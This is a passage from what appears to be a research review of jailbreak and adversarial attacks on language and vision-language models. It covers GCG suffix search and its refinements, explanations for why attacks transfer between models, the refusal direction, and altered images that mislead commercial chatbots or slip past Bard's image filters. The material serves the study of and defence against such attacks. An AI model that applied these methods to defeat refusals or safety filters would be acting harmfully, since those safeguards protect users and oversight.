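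Li and colleagues start from the gap between GCG's token gradient and the true effect of swapping a token. They compare it to the gap in image transfer attacks between the surrogate's gradient and the true effect of a change on the target. If the comparison holds, techniques that make a surrogate's gradient a better guide to the target might also make a token gradient a better guide to real swaps. With a perfect guide, GCG could make the top-ranked swap without testing a large set of candidates.

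The analogy is imperfect because the two errors have different causes. The first comes from differences between models, and the second from the size of a jump within one model. A technique that corrects the first may not correct the second, so each technique has to be tested separately on language models.

The first technique, the skip gradient method, relies on the structure of a transformer. Each block adds a correction R(z) to an internal representation z, so its output is z + R(z). The gradient flows back through both parts, and the method scales down the part that comes through R. In one dimension, the derivative becomes 1 + γR′(z) instead of 1 + R′(z), where γ is between 0 and 1.

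Scaling down the gradient through the residual module helped because it conflicted with the gradient through the direct path in most blocks of Llama-2-7B-Chat. If the residual module's derivative, R′(z), is −0.6, the ordinary derivative is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. With γ = 0.5, it is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so less of the direct signal cancels out. To check which path mattered more, Li and colleagues changed a token in the prompt and fed the resulting internal values into one path at a time. The loss changed much more when they altered the direct path. When they scaled down the gradient through the direct path instead, the attack stopped working entirely.

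The second technique, the intermediate level attack, first runs an ordinary attack and records how it moves the model's internal representation of an image. It then pushes the representation further in that direction. This made GCG worse when applied unchanged to Llama 2. The projection onto this direction had a correlation of at most 0.5 with the loss at any layer, while the figure for the ordinary gradient was above 0.8 in the later layers. Li and colleagues then applied the technique to the representation of a single token, which improved GCG.

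The table shows the results of building a separate suffix for each of 100 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat. An exact match means the model produced the whole target sentence word for word. The HarmBench judge determined attack success. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Exact match | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 54 | 38 |
| With the skip gradient method | 72 | 62 |
| With the intermediate level attack, copied directly | 44 | not reported |
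| With the intermediate level attack, adapted | 70 | 59 |
| With the skip gradient method and the adapted attack | 87 | 68 |

Part of the large rise from 38% to 68% is due to a weak baseline, because Li and colleagues gave all these methods far fewer candidate swaps to test than GCG normally uses. Standard GCG reached 44%, though it took 85 minutes per suffix instead of three. On Mistral-7B, standard GCG did almost as well as the combined method (92% against 93%), so the benefit there was nearly all speed.

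The gains were again much smaller after transfer. Li and colleagues built ten universal suffixes with each method on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Average success on that model rose from 26.7% with GCG to 60.3% with the combined method, but average success on GPT-3.5 Turbo rose only from 38.3% to 45.2%. Much of the gain on GPT-3.5 Turbo came from one suffix that worked on 81% of requests. Without the best suffix from each method, the averages there would be about 37% for GCG and 41% for the combined method.

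The results also depended heavily on luck. Across ten runs of the same search, the success rate of plain GCG's universal suffixes on Llama-2-7B-Chat ranged from 0.4% to 55.8%. Comparing only one or two suffixes from each method, as many papers do, could therefore easily rank the methods in the wrong order.

*TAO-Attack* describes the flaw in GCG's gradient in another way. The linear estimate multiplies the gradient by the step from the old token to the new one, so it can favour a long step in a poor direction. Suppose the loss falls fastest along the first of two dimensions. A swap that moves the token by (1, 0) gets a score of 1, while one that moves it by (2, 4) gets a score of 2, even though most of that movement is along the second dimension. *TAO-Attack* therefore considers the direction of a swap before its length, a change that isn't borrowed from image attacks.

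### Independent comparisons

Results from separate papers are hard to compare because success rates vary widely even for the GCG baseline. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) collects published GCG success rates on Llama-2-7B that range from 23.7% to 88%, and attributes the spread to randomness in the search. Differences between experiments must also contribute. Zou and colleagues got 88% when they tested one suffix on the same 25 requests they had used to build it, but only 56% when they built a separate suffix for each request. A gain of a few points over GCG therefore means little unless both methods ran under the same conditions.

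*Claudini* (2026) provides such a comparison. It used AI agents to design new attack algorithms and, as baselines, tested 33 existing methods, including MAC, with equal computing budgets. The paper introduced none of the three methods below, so there was no obvious reason to favour one over another.

One set of tests attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The attacks tried to make it label 40 harmful requests as safe. Among existing methods, one from Li and colleagues did best, with 19 successes (47.5%), while MAC had 16 (40%) and *TAO-Attack* had 12 (30%). MAC was competitive, since a gap of three successes is too small to show that it is weaker than the top method. These scores don't show how much momentum contributed, which would require comparing MAC with plain GCG on the same requests.

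A second set of tests measured how well each method could force a model to produce ten random tokens, with no harmful request involved. The strongest existing method included the skip gradient technique of Li and colleagues. This technique, which was designed to help image attacks transfer, has therefore proved useful to other researchers for searching for text, though it had only a modest effect on transfer between language models.

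The agents' own designs provide similar evidence. Two agents worked independently on the safeguard model. One agent's best algorithm combined MAC's averaged gradients with the scoring rule from *TAO-Attack* and reached 75%. The other agent built on a different version of GCG and reached 80%. Momentum was useful in the first algorithm but evidently wasn't essential. On the random-token task, an early design that combined momentum with the skip gradient technique did poorly, and the agent abandoned it. The best design kept a mild form of the skip gradient technique and added an optimiser that treats tokens as continuous values during the search.

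*Claudini* also reports that algorithms developed on some models "transfer" to others. One algorithm succeeded every time on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. But it used Meta-SecAlign's own weights to build new strings, so this isn't a transfer attack in the usual sense.

### Shorter searches

Another possible remedy for a search that runs too long, besides momentum, is to divide its steps among several short searches. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this with GCG's usual 500 steps in *Breadth Beats Depth*, continuing the most promising searches and choosing a final suffix from all the results. They built the suffixes on Llama-2-7B-Chat and tested them on 200 HarmBench requests. They report that average success on seven other models rose from 52.5% to 69.7%, but their figures for the individual models average 52.7% and 68.7%.

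Much of this improvement in transfer may come simply from finding a better suffix, rather than from avoiding overfitting in a long search. Success on the surrogate rose even more than transfer did, from 43.7% to 78.7%. An overfitted suffix should do well on its surrogate and badly elsewhere, but the suffix from the single long search did badly on both. That search seems to have got stuck on a poor suffix.

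The method of choosing the final suffix strongly affected transfer. GCG picks the suffix with the lowest average loss, but a suffix can get a low average by doing extremely well on easy requests. Xiao and colleagues also considered the average loss on the hardest half of the requests and the share of requests with a loss below a set threshold. Average transfer was 57.0% when they used these measures only to decide which short searches to continue, and 66.6% when they used them only to choose the final suffix. Low average loss on the surrogate is evidently a poor guide to transfer, as the search by Zou and colleagues had already suggested.

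The absolute success rates are probably inflated, because every prompt also told the model how to begin its reply. A similar instruction had raised success on GPT-4 in the 2023 tests even without a suffix. Xiao and colleagues don't report success rates for their instruction alone, so it's unclear how much the suffixes contributed. The instruction may help explain why their plain GCG suffixes succeeded 44.8% of the time on a Gemini 2.5 Flash model, when GCG strings had almost no effect on most recent closed models in other tests.

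The benefit also varied widely between targets. Success rose from 43.3% to 80.5% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only from 5.8% to 7.2% on Gemma-7B. When Xiao and colleagues used Yi-1.5-9B-Chat as the surrogate instead, average transfer rose from 43.1% to 63.4%, but success on Llama-2-7B-Chat reached only 17.0%, and it stayed at 4% or below with the two other attacks they tried. The caption to these last results states that the standard deviations are placeholders, so the paper gives no reliable measure of how much the results vary between runs.

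## Why do attacks transfer, and is the cause the same for images and text?

A better search can produce a stronger suffix, but it doesn't explain why a suffix built on one model works on another. Between 2017 and 2019, researchers studied the same question for image classifiers and proposed three explanations: nearby decision boundaries, fragile features that models learn from their data, and aligned gradients. These explanations overlap, and each leads to predictions about language models.

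### Decision boundaries that lie close together

A classifier's decision boundary is the surface in the space of all possible inputs where its label changes. An attack succeeds by pushing an input across that surface. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured how close the boundaries are for pairs of models and counted the independent directions that lead across both.

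They counted directions by looking for changes at right angles to one another, so that no change was a mixture of the others. A change r of length 1 counted only if it achieved at least a fraction α of the greatest possible rise in the loss, meaning g·r ≥ α‖g‖, where g is the gradient of the loss. They proved that there are at most 1/α² such changes, rounded down, and never more than the number of input dimensions. An attack that needs half of the greatest rise has 4 independent directions available, while one that needs only a fifth has 25.

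"The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples" tested two fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits and found an average of 44 directions in which perturbing an image fooled the surrogate, 25 of which also fooled the target. Random combinations of these directions fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time. Two convolutional networks shared far fewer directions, about 2 out of 15, yet random combinations still fooled the target 63% of the time. The number of shared directions is therefore only a rough guide to how often attacks transfer.

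The distance between the two models' boundaries explains more about why attacks transfer. In one experiment, an attack had to change an image of a digit by 1.64 units to cross the surrogate's boundary, and the target's boundary was on average only 0.32 units nearer or further in the same direction. The attacks could change an image by up to 5 units, so they usually went past both boundaries. Adversarial training of the target increased the gap between the boundaries to 0.63 units, which was still too small to stop transfer. The small gap also helps explain why the digits that Szegedy and colleagues altered in 2013 transferred much better when the changes were larger.

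Tramèr and colleagues found that the models' boundaries were also close to each other in random directions and in directions leading to a real digit of another class. The models had apparently learned similar boundaries overall, which let attacks transfer between them.

But accurate models don't have to share weaknesses, as Tramèr and colleagues showed. They trained a linear model and a quadratic model to tell 3s from 7s. Both were over 98% accurate, and attacks transferred between them more than 60% of the time. They then altered two central pixels in every image so that the pixels had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. The quadratic model can tell the digits apart by multiplying the two pixels, but a linear model can't use them because neither pixel is informative by itself. Small changes still fooled each model, but attacks no longer transferred in either direction because the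 models now relied on different signals.

### Fragile features in the data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offered a reason why separately trained models would rely on the same signals. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

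E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

Suppose a faint texture scores +0.1 on average for dogs and −0.1 for cats. This feature helps a classifier tell them apart, but an attacker who can shift the score by 0.3 can reverse what it indicates. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't discourage a model from using such a feature, even if people can't see it.

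To test whether these features exist, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training picture slightly so that a standard model assigned it a new label, then gave the picture that label. The resulting data looks mislabelled to a person, since a dog marked "cat" still looks like a dog. They trained new models on this data and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures. The table shows accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and on a simplified version of ImageNet.

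| Labels in the training data | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| New label chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| New label fixed by the original class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The last row is the strictest test. If every dog image is labeled "cat", a model that learns what dogs look like will label ordinary dogs wrongly. The model trained on CIFAR-10 still classified 43.7% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. It must have learned from the tiny alterations, so they contained real information about the classes.

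Transfer then follows, because two models trained on similar data will probably learn many of the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five kinds of network on relabelled data made with a ResNet-50. The kinds that learned most from this data were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. This result supports the explanation, though five networks is a small sample.

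Fragile features can't be the only source of adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Nakkiran, who built examples that didn't transfer and from which a new model learned nothing useful. This result supports the Ilyas group's explanation of transfer, because attacks that avoid the shared features should work only on the model they were built for. The division between robust and fragile features may also be less clear than the group's definitions imply. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) describes the two kinds as entangled, and uses the link between them to build targeted attacks that transfer well.

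### Aligned gradients and simple surrogates

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a formula for how much damage a transferred attack should do. If an attacker moves an input a small distance ε along the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss rises by about

Δℓ ≈ ε · S · R

Here S is the length of the target's gradient, which measures how sensitive the target is to small changes. R is the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients. R equals 1 when the attacker has the target itself and 0 when the gradients are at right angles.

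High transfer does not prove that two models are alike, because it also depends on the target's own weakness. In the formula, S is that weakness and R is the target's resemblance to the surrogate. A fragile target with S = 4 gives a rise of 1.2ε even if the surrogate matches it poorly, with R = 0.3. A sturdier target with S = 1 gives a rise of only 0.9ε even if the surrogate matches it very well, with R = 0.9.

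Liu and colleagues found that untargeted attacks usually transferred between ImageNet classifiers even though the classifiers' gradients were almost at right angles. This seems to conflict with the formula, but a small departure from a right angle can matter a lot in a space with so many dimensions. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 0.003 in size. Gradients 87 degrees apart have a cosine of about 0.05, roughly 20 times larger. The formula also assumes that the loss rises in proportion to the change in the image, which becomes less accurate as the change grows.

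Demontis and colleagues add that an attack transfers badly if the surrogate's loss would look very different after training on another sample of the same data. The attacker may then find an input where the loss is high only for that surrogate. They report that simpler models, which vary less between samples, usually make better surrogates. Dong and colleagues reduced a similar kind of overfitting by using momentum to steady the search, whereas the remedy here is to use a smoother surrogate.

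### What the image explanations predict for text

If nearby boundaries cause transfer, a jailbreak that easily overcomes the surrogate's refusal should transfer more often than one that barely does. If fragile features cause it, models trained on similar text should share weaknesses even if different companies built them. A direct test of the fragile-features explanation would be to train a model on requests whose labels depend only on their suffixes, then check whether it can classify ordinary requests. None of the work on suffixes described here includes this test.

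Demontis and colleagues' formula predicts that some targets will be easy to attack from almost any surrogate. Biswas and colleagues' results fit this well, since attack success depended far more on the target than on the surrogate. Demontis and colleagues' prediction about simple surrogates is harder to check, because language models of different sizes usually differ in training too.

Researchers can't easily apply the formula to text. Its straight-line estimate is unreliable for token swaps, and models with different tokenizers share no set of directions in which to measure an angle. Researchers therefore need another measure of similarity to test whether similar models share jailbreaks.

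### Surrogates that learned from the target

Zou and colleagues guessed in 2023 that their suffixes worked so well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna, their main surrogate, had learned from ChatGPT's answers. This is a form of distillation, or training one model to reproduce another's outputs. They cited earlier findings that image attacks transfer better between distilled models. Papernot and colleagues got high success rates with surrogates trained on the target's own labels, which fits this explanation.

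Later results give the guess little support. If it were the main explanation, suffixes built on Vicuna should work unusually well on GPT-3.5. But in tests by Nurlanov and colleagues, they worked less often than suffixes built on Llama 2 or Qwen, and Biswas and colleagues found no advantage for Vicuna over Llama 2. GPT-3.5 may simply have been an easy target, since it also answered many plain harmful requests when Luo and Han allowed several tries.

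These comparisons don't rule out a benefit from distillation, because Vicuna's weak refusal training may make it a poor surrogate and hide any advantage from its resemblance to GPT-3.5. A better test would compare one surrogate before and after distillation from the target.

### Testing similarity directly

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran that test after a broader survey of 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, making 10,329 inputs, and sampled ten answers to each input from every model.

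A language model judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. Angell and colleagues define a jailbreak's strength on the source model as its average score over the ten answers, and its success on the target model as its highest score over the ten. The second measure is generous because one harmful answer in ten is enough for a high score.

Angell and colleagues measured the similarity of two models by comparing how they group harmless text. A model represents each prompt internally as a long list of numbers. The researchers recorded these lists for 10,000 harmless prompts and found each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours in each model. The similarity of two models is the number of neighbour links they share, divided by the number that appear in either. If the models share 60 of the 100 neighbours on average, the similarity is 60/140, or 0.43. Two models that grouped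 prompts at random would share about one neighbour in 100.

This measure works for models with different tokenizers and internal sizes because it compares only lists of neighbours. Using harmless prompts also keeps refusals out of the comparison as far as possible. Angell and colleagues took the representations from a point 80% of the way through each model because that depth predicted transfer best, and this choice may slightly inflate the results.

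Their main transfer score is the chance that a jailbreak that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than one that failed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. If only two of ten jailbreaks work on a target, and they are the two strongest on the source, the score is 1 even though 80% of the jailbreaks failed. A high score therefore shows that the same jailbreaks tend to work on both models, but it doesn't show how many work.

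No pair of highly similar models had a low transfer score, but some pairs of dissimilar models had high ones. Similarity was therefore a good sign that jailbreaks would transfer, but it wasn't necessary. Some jailbreaks may work on otherwise dissimilar models because they exploit gaps common to most safety training, such as a lack of examples in rare languages.

The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which Angell and colleagues take as a sign that it strengthens with scale. But that group has only six models, and three of them are 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. The full set of 380 pairs counts each pair of models twice, once in each direction, and Angell and colleagues averaged the two directions, which hides any asymmetry. Models from one family probably share training data and safety methods as well as representations, so the survey can't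 show which of these matters for transfer.

The distillation experiment addresses part of this problem. Angell and colleagues chose three pairs of models from different families and trained one model in each pair on the other's answers to harmless instructions. They also included some of the trained model's own refusals so that it would keep refusing harmful requests. The models became more alike. In the pair with the largest gain, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in 100 to about 59.

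Jailbreaks that were strong on the retrained model then worked better on the model it had learned from. This held for the fixed set of jailbreaks and for new GCG suffixes built on the retrained models. The suffix result matters most here because most of the 33 strategies in the survey were not optimised suffixes. It is also the best evidence for the idea behind Zou and colleagues' guess, even if that idea doesn't explain their own result on GPT-3.5.

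The experiment doesn't quite prove that similarity caused the improvement. Similarity rose quickly early in training and then levelled off, while transfer changed in a different pattern. Angell and colleagues suggest that this is because they measured similarity at only one layer. Training may also have made the surrogate harder to jailbreak. In that case, only the most powerful attacks would count as strong on the surrogate, and these would do better on any target. Training the same surrogate on a third model's answers would help separate these effects.

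### The refusal direction

The fragile-features explanation concerns what models learn from data, whereas a jailbreak has to defeat something that developers add later. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the internal mechanism that produces refusals. They averaged a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it reads) over harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted:

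v = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

Suppose a toy model has two activation values, which average (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Then v = (2, 0), and only the first value matters for refusal. Real activations have thousands of values. For each model, Arditi and colleagues compared many candidate vectors to find the one that best controlled refusal.

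Arditi and colleagues found such a direction in all 13 open models they tested. When they removed the activity along this direction, models that normally refused nearly all harmful requests answered many of them. Adding activity along it had the opposite effect. One Gemma model refused to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues also appended one adversarial suffix to 128 harmful requests to a small Qwen model. Activity along the refusal direction fell to about the level for harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. The parts of the model that contributed most to the refusal direction normally attended to the harmful request, but their attention shifted to the adversarial suffix when it was added. This is consistent with one suffix working on many requests, since the suffix doesn't need to change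 what each request means. However, the analysis covers only one suffix and one model.

Models may also have more than one "refusal direction". *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports different directions for different kinds of refusal, such as refusing an unsafe request and declining a task the model can't do. But steering a model along any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones.

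*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, summarises two further findings from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for recognising harm and for refusing, so a jailbroken model may answer a request even though it internally represents that request as harmful.

The presence of a refusal direction in every model doesn't by itself explain why attacks transfer. Each model has its own direction in its own activation space, and for an attack to transfer, the same text must reduce activation along the direction in both models. The direction's presence also doesn't explain why suffixes seldom transferred to preference-optimised models in the tests by Meade and colleagues, because Arditi and colleagues found it both in preference-optimised models (Llama 2 and Gemma) and in models they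 classify as aligned by fine-tuning (Qwen and Yi).

### Which requests and suffixes transfer

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues used the refusal direction to predict transfer. They built 10,000 GCG suffixes on each of four open models. For each request and suffix, they measured how strongly the request alone activated the refusal direction, how much the suffix reduced that activation, and how much it shifted the model's activations in other directions.

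In the toy model, a harmful request at (3, 1) has a score of 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6 along v = (2, 0). If a suffix moves the request to (1.2, 1.5), the score falls to 2.4. The suffix's push away from refusal is this drop in score, 3.6, and its movement perpendicular to v is 0.5.

The next table shows how each measure was related to success in a statistical model that included all three. A positive number means success was more likely as the measure increased. The first four columns cover transfer between requests on a single model, and the last covers transfer between models.

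| Measure | Qwen 2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.2 to Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push away from refusal | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 | 1.34 |
| Request's own refusal activity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) | −1.26 |
| Movement in other directions | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

How far a suffix pushed the model away from refusal was the most consistent predictor of success. For transfer between models, its coefficient was 1.34, so an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 3.8. That would raise a 5% chance of success to about 17%. Requests that strongly activated the refusal direction were generally harder to jailbreak. Similarity in meaning between the request used to build a suffix and the new request explained at most about 5% of the variation in success.

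The results for single models are limited evidence, because a suffix that makes a model stop refusing will almost inevitably reduce the activity that accompanies refusal. The strength of the push therefore partly measures success. For this reason, Ball and colleagues also changed the suffix search on Llama 3.2 to reward a stronger push. At the best setting, the success rate across requests rose from 1.4% to 2.1%, but rewarding the push too heavily lowered it to 0.9%.

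Huang and colleagues improved GCG's results on GPT-4o by adding refusal suppression, which is stronger evidence on transfer between models. Weakening refusal activity in one model seems to help a suffix weaken refusals in another.

Suffixes transferred better from the more strictly trained Llama 3.2 to Qwen than in the opposite direction, but the surrogate's stricter training may have little to do with this. Qwen may simply be a weak target, since it was the easiest of the four models to jailbreak with suffixes built on itself. Suffixes built on Qwen succeeded so rarely against Llama 3.2 that none of the three measures significantly predicted success. A single pair of models barely tests either explanation.

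### One explanation or two?

The refusal direction fits the definition of a fragile feature well. If y is +1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, a model's activity along the refusal direction usually agrees with y, but an attacker who can append any string can often make it disagree. In this broad sense, image attacks and jailbreaks exploit the same kind of weakness. Both target a signal that works on ordinary inputs but that an attacker can change without changing the input's meaning.

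However, Ilyas and colleagues went further and showed that the alterations in their images contained information that helped new models recognise ordinary pictures. No comparable evidence shows that a gibberish suffix contains information about which requests are harmless. The suffix may simply interfere with the refusal mechanism, much as the one studied by Arditi and colleagues drew attention away from the request. This explanation would also be more likely if a jailbroken model still recognises harm, as Zhao and colleagues found.

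The causes of sharing may differ as well. Image classifiers trained on the same photographs can learn the same fragile features even if their developers work independently. Language models also learn from similar text, but refusals depend on later training that differs between companies. Two companies' models could therefore rely on different internal signals to refuse, much as the marked pixels led Tramèr and colleagues' two models to use different signals for the same task.

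The transfer results support a role for both. Angell and colleagues found that learning from a target's harmless answers improved transfer, which suggests that general similarity matters even when the surrogate learns nothing new about the target's refusals. But Du and colleagues stopped suffixes from transferring from a model to a defended copy of it by training a small set of weights added to the copy. The copy presumably still represents ordinary text much as the original does, so general similarity can't be enough.

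The formula from Demontis and colleagues is useful for combining these findings, although it doesn't literally apply to text. Shared representations make it more likely that one string will affect two models in similar ways, while the target's safety training influences how strong that effect must be for the attack to succeed. On this view, image attacks and jailbreaks transfer for the same general reason, but language models also have safety training, which can vary separately. This seems the most plausible reading of the evidence, though few experiments have tested it directly.

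A good test would be to give several copies of one base model different refusal training, give different base models the same refusal training, and measure how well suffixes transfer within each group. Meade and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of two training methods, but they tested only direct attacks, not transfer.

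## Do altered images transfer between language models that can see?

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts pictures as well as text. Most have three parts. An image encoder turns a picture into embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing its content. A small network called a projector converts these into vectors like those the language model computes from tokens, and the language model then processes them along with the user's words. Developers often use a ready-made encoder such as CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with their captions.

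Language models that can see are a natural test because they take images, like the targets of the older attacks, and produce text, like the targets of the newer ones. An attacker can adjust pixels in small steps, which avoids GCG's slow token swaps and removes the need for surrogates to share a tokenizer. If suffixes transfer badly mainly because text is hard to search, altered images should transfer better.

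An attacker can alter an image so that a model misdescribes it, for example by calling a panda a cat. An attacker can also use an image as a jailbreak, which makes the model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Experiments on whether these attacks transfer between models have had nearly opposite results for the two types.

### Misdescription and the attack on Bard

The first attacks on commercial models came out of research on surrogate ensembles. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-Based Adversarial Attacks*, asked what makes an image that fools several surrogates fool another model too. Let pᵢ be the altered image closest to x that works best against model i, and let Hᵢ describe how sharply the attacker's loss curves there. Assuming that curvature and distance are uncorrelated, they showed that

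E[(x − pᵢ)ᵀHᵢ(x − pᵢ)] ≤ E[‖Hᵢ‖] · E[‖x − pᵢ‖²]

The left side measures how far x falls short of the best attack on each model. In one dimension, a curvature of 4 and a distance of 0.5 give 4 × 0.5² = 1. Either reducing the curvature to 1 or halving the distance cuts this to 0.25. Chen and colleagues therefore searched for images that have a flat loss and lie close to the best points of all the surrogates. Against classifiers with strong defences, they report success rates about 30 points higher than MI-FGSM with averaged logits. Each step takes twice as much computation, but their method still did better with half as many steps.

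They also tried the method on Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. They got Bard to misdescribe 12 of 100 photographs, using three open image encoders as surrogates and the usual limit of 16 on pixel changes. Doubling the limit raised this to 28.

A follow-up study had the same first author as the 2017 momentum paper. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, kept the limit of 16 but ran the search for 500 steps instead of ten. Their main attack pushes the picture's embeddings away from those of the original x₀ in every surrogate encoder fᵢ, by maximising

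Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x₀)‖²

Each encoder contributes a single distance, so the attacker can combine encoders whose embeddings have different lengths. Dong and colleagues sent the same 100 altered images to four chatbots. They counted an attack as successful only if the chatbot got the main object wrong, and ignored errors in colour, number or background. The figures are percentages.

| Target | Wrong object, unaltered images | Wrong object, altered images | Altered images rejected |
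|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | 0 | 22 | 5 |
| GPT-4V | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Bing Chat | 2 | 26 | 30 |
| ERNIE Bot | 4 | 86 | 0 |

The low error rates without an attack mean that the altered pixels caused nearly all the errors. The rates differ between targets partly because Bing Chat often rejected noisy pictures, while GPT-4V tended to describe them vaguely.

A second attack used complete open vision-language models as surrogates and tried to make them produce a chosen wrong sentence. It fooled Bard only 10% of the time. Dong and colleagues suggest that image encoders resemble one another more than language models do, especially since commercial language models are much larger than those in the surrogates. The two attacks aren't directly comparable, because only this one was targeted.

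They also tested whether the ensemble helped, though on only 20 images. Attacks on a single encoder fooled Bard on none or one of them, attacks on two encoders on two or three, and the attack on all three encoders on four. These numbers are tiny, but they rise with the number of encoders, as the results with image classifiers did with the number of models.

Bard had filters that rejected pictures of faces and violent or pornographic pictures. Dong and colleagues used open face detectors as surrogates to get face pictures past the face filter. They succeeded with 4% of pictures from one collection and 8% from another, and with 7% and 38% when they doubled the limit on pixel changes. For the filter on violent and pornographic content, they used ordinary image encoders as surrogates, because some open filters of this kind are small classifiers built on CLIP. *Attack Bard* (Dong, Chen and colleagues,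 2023), the study's code release, reports a 36% success rate against this filter. An altered image can therefore defeat a safeguard on another company's system, at least when that safeguard is an image classifier.

### Choosing what the model sees

Research since 2025 has mostly tried to make the model describe a picture the attacker chose instead of the one it was shown. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) claims in its title a success rate above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Its method, M-Attack, alters an image so that several encoders all represent random crops of it similarly to the target picture. The method relies on the hypothesis that vision-language models extract some of the same meaning from pictures.

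M-Attack did much worse on Claude 3.5. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports that, with three CLIP encoders as surrogates, M-Attack got the model to give the chosen description for only 7% of images, although it fooled the model in some way for 52%. The newer SGHA-Attack method raised these rates to 26% and 67%. Targeted attacks are much harder than untargeted ones, as they were with classifiers in 2016.

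The rates also depend on how closely the description must match. In most of these studies, a language model scores the similarity between the target's descriptions of the altered image and of the chosen picture. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025) includes results for a strict threshold of 0.9 out of 1. At that threshold, its own attack succeeded on 11.2% of images with GPT-4o, 12.1% with GPT-4.1, and under 1% with Claude 3.5 and 3.7. M-Attack, which has a reported success rate of 90%, succeeded on only 4.7% with GPT-4o.

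The most recent results come from *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026), which extends that work. The attack matches the altered image to the chosen picture both as a whole and patch by patch, and varies its brightness and colour balance during the search. The experiments used five surrogates (three versions of CLIP, another image encoder called DINOv2 and a small vision-language model), 1,000 pairs of pictures and the usual pixel limit of 16. GPT-4o judged the descriptions, and a similarity of 0.5 counted as a success. The table gives percentages for this attack and the two strongest earlier ones, all using the same surrogates.

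| Target | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4 | 45.3 | 69.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.3 | 72.4 | 82.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.5 | 67.3 | 77.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3 | 31.5 | 61.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9 | 68.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3 | 71.3 | 81.2 |

Success rates ranged from 55.7% to 82.2% across the 11 closed models that Jia and colleagues tested. Chance matches between unrelated pictures can't explain this, because two older attacks averaged under 1% on the first six models with the same judge. But the 0.5 similarity threshold for success is lenient. The average similarity was 0.60 on those six models and 0.54 on the five added in August 2026, so a typical description shares the chosen picture's subject without matching it closely.

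Jia and colleagues also chose some of the attack's settings by testing 100 image pairs on the first six closed models, which a pure transfer attack would not involve. This seems to have made little difference. Their attack averaged 85.5% on the 100 pairs and 75.0% on the full set, but the two earlier attacks also did ten points better on the 100 pairs, because those pairs were easier.

Cleaning up the image before giving it to the model defends only partly against the attack. On the 100 pairs, JPEG compression lowered the average success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%. The most effective of six defences, a network designed to remove the perturbation, lowered it to 58.7%.

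### Image jailbreaks

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested image jailbreaks on more than 40 open models and found almost no transfer, which may be surprising given the earlier results. Most of the models came from a family called Prismatic, which combines various encoders and language models in a standard way, so the researchers could check which shared parts affected transfer. They built 18 of the models themselves.

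Each image was optimised to make harmful answers to a whole set of requests more likely, then tested on new requests. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and useful the answers were, which is a stricter test than checking them for particular phrases.

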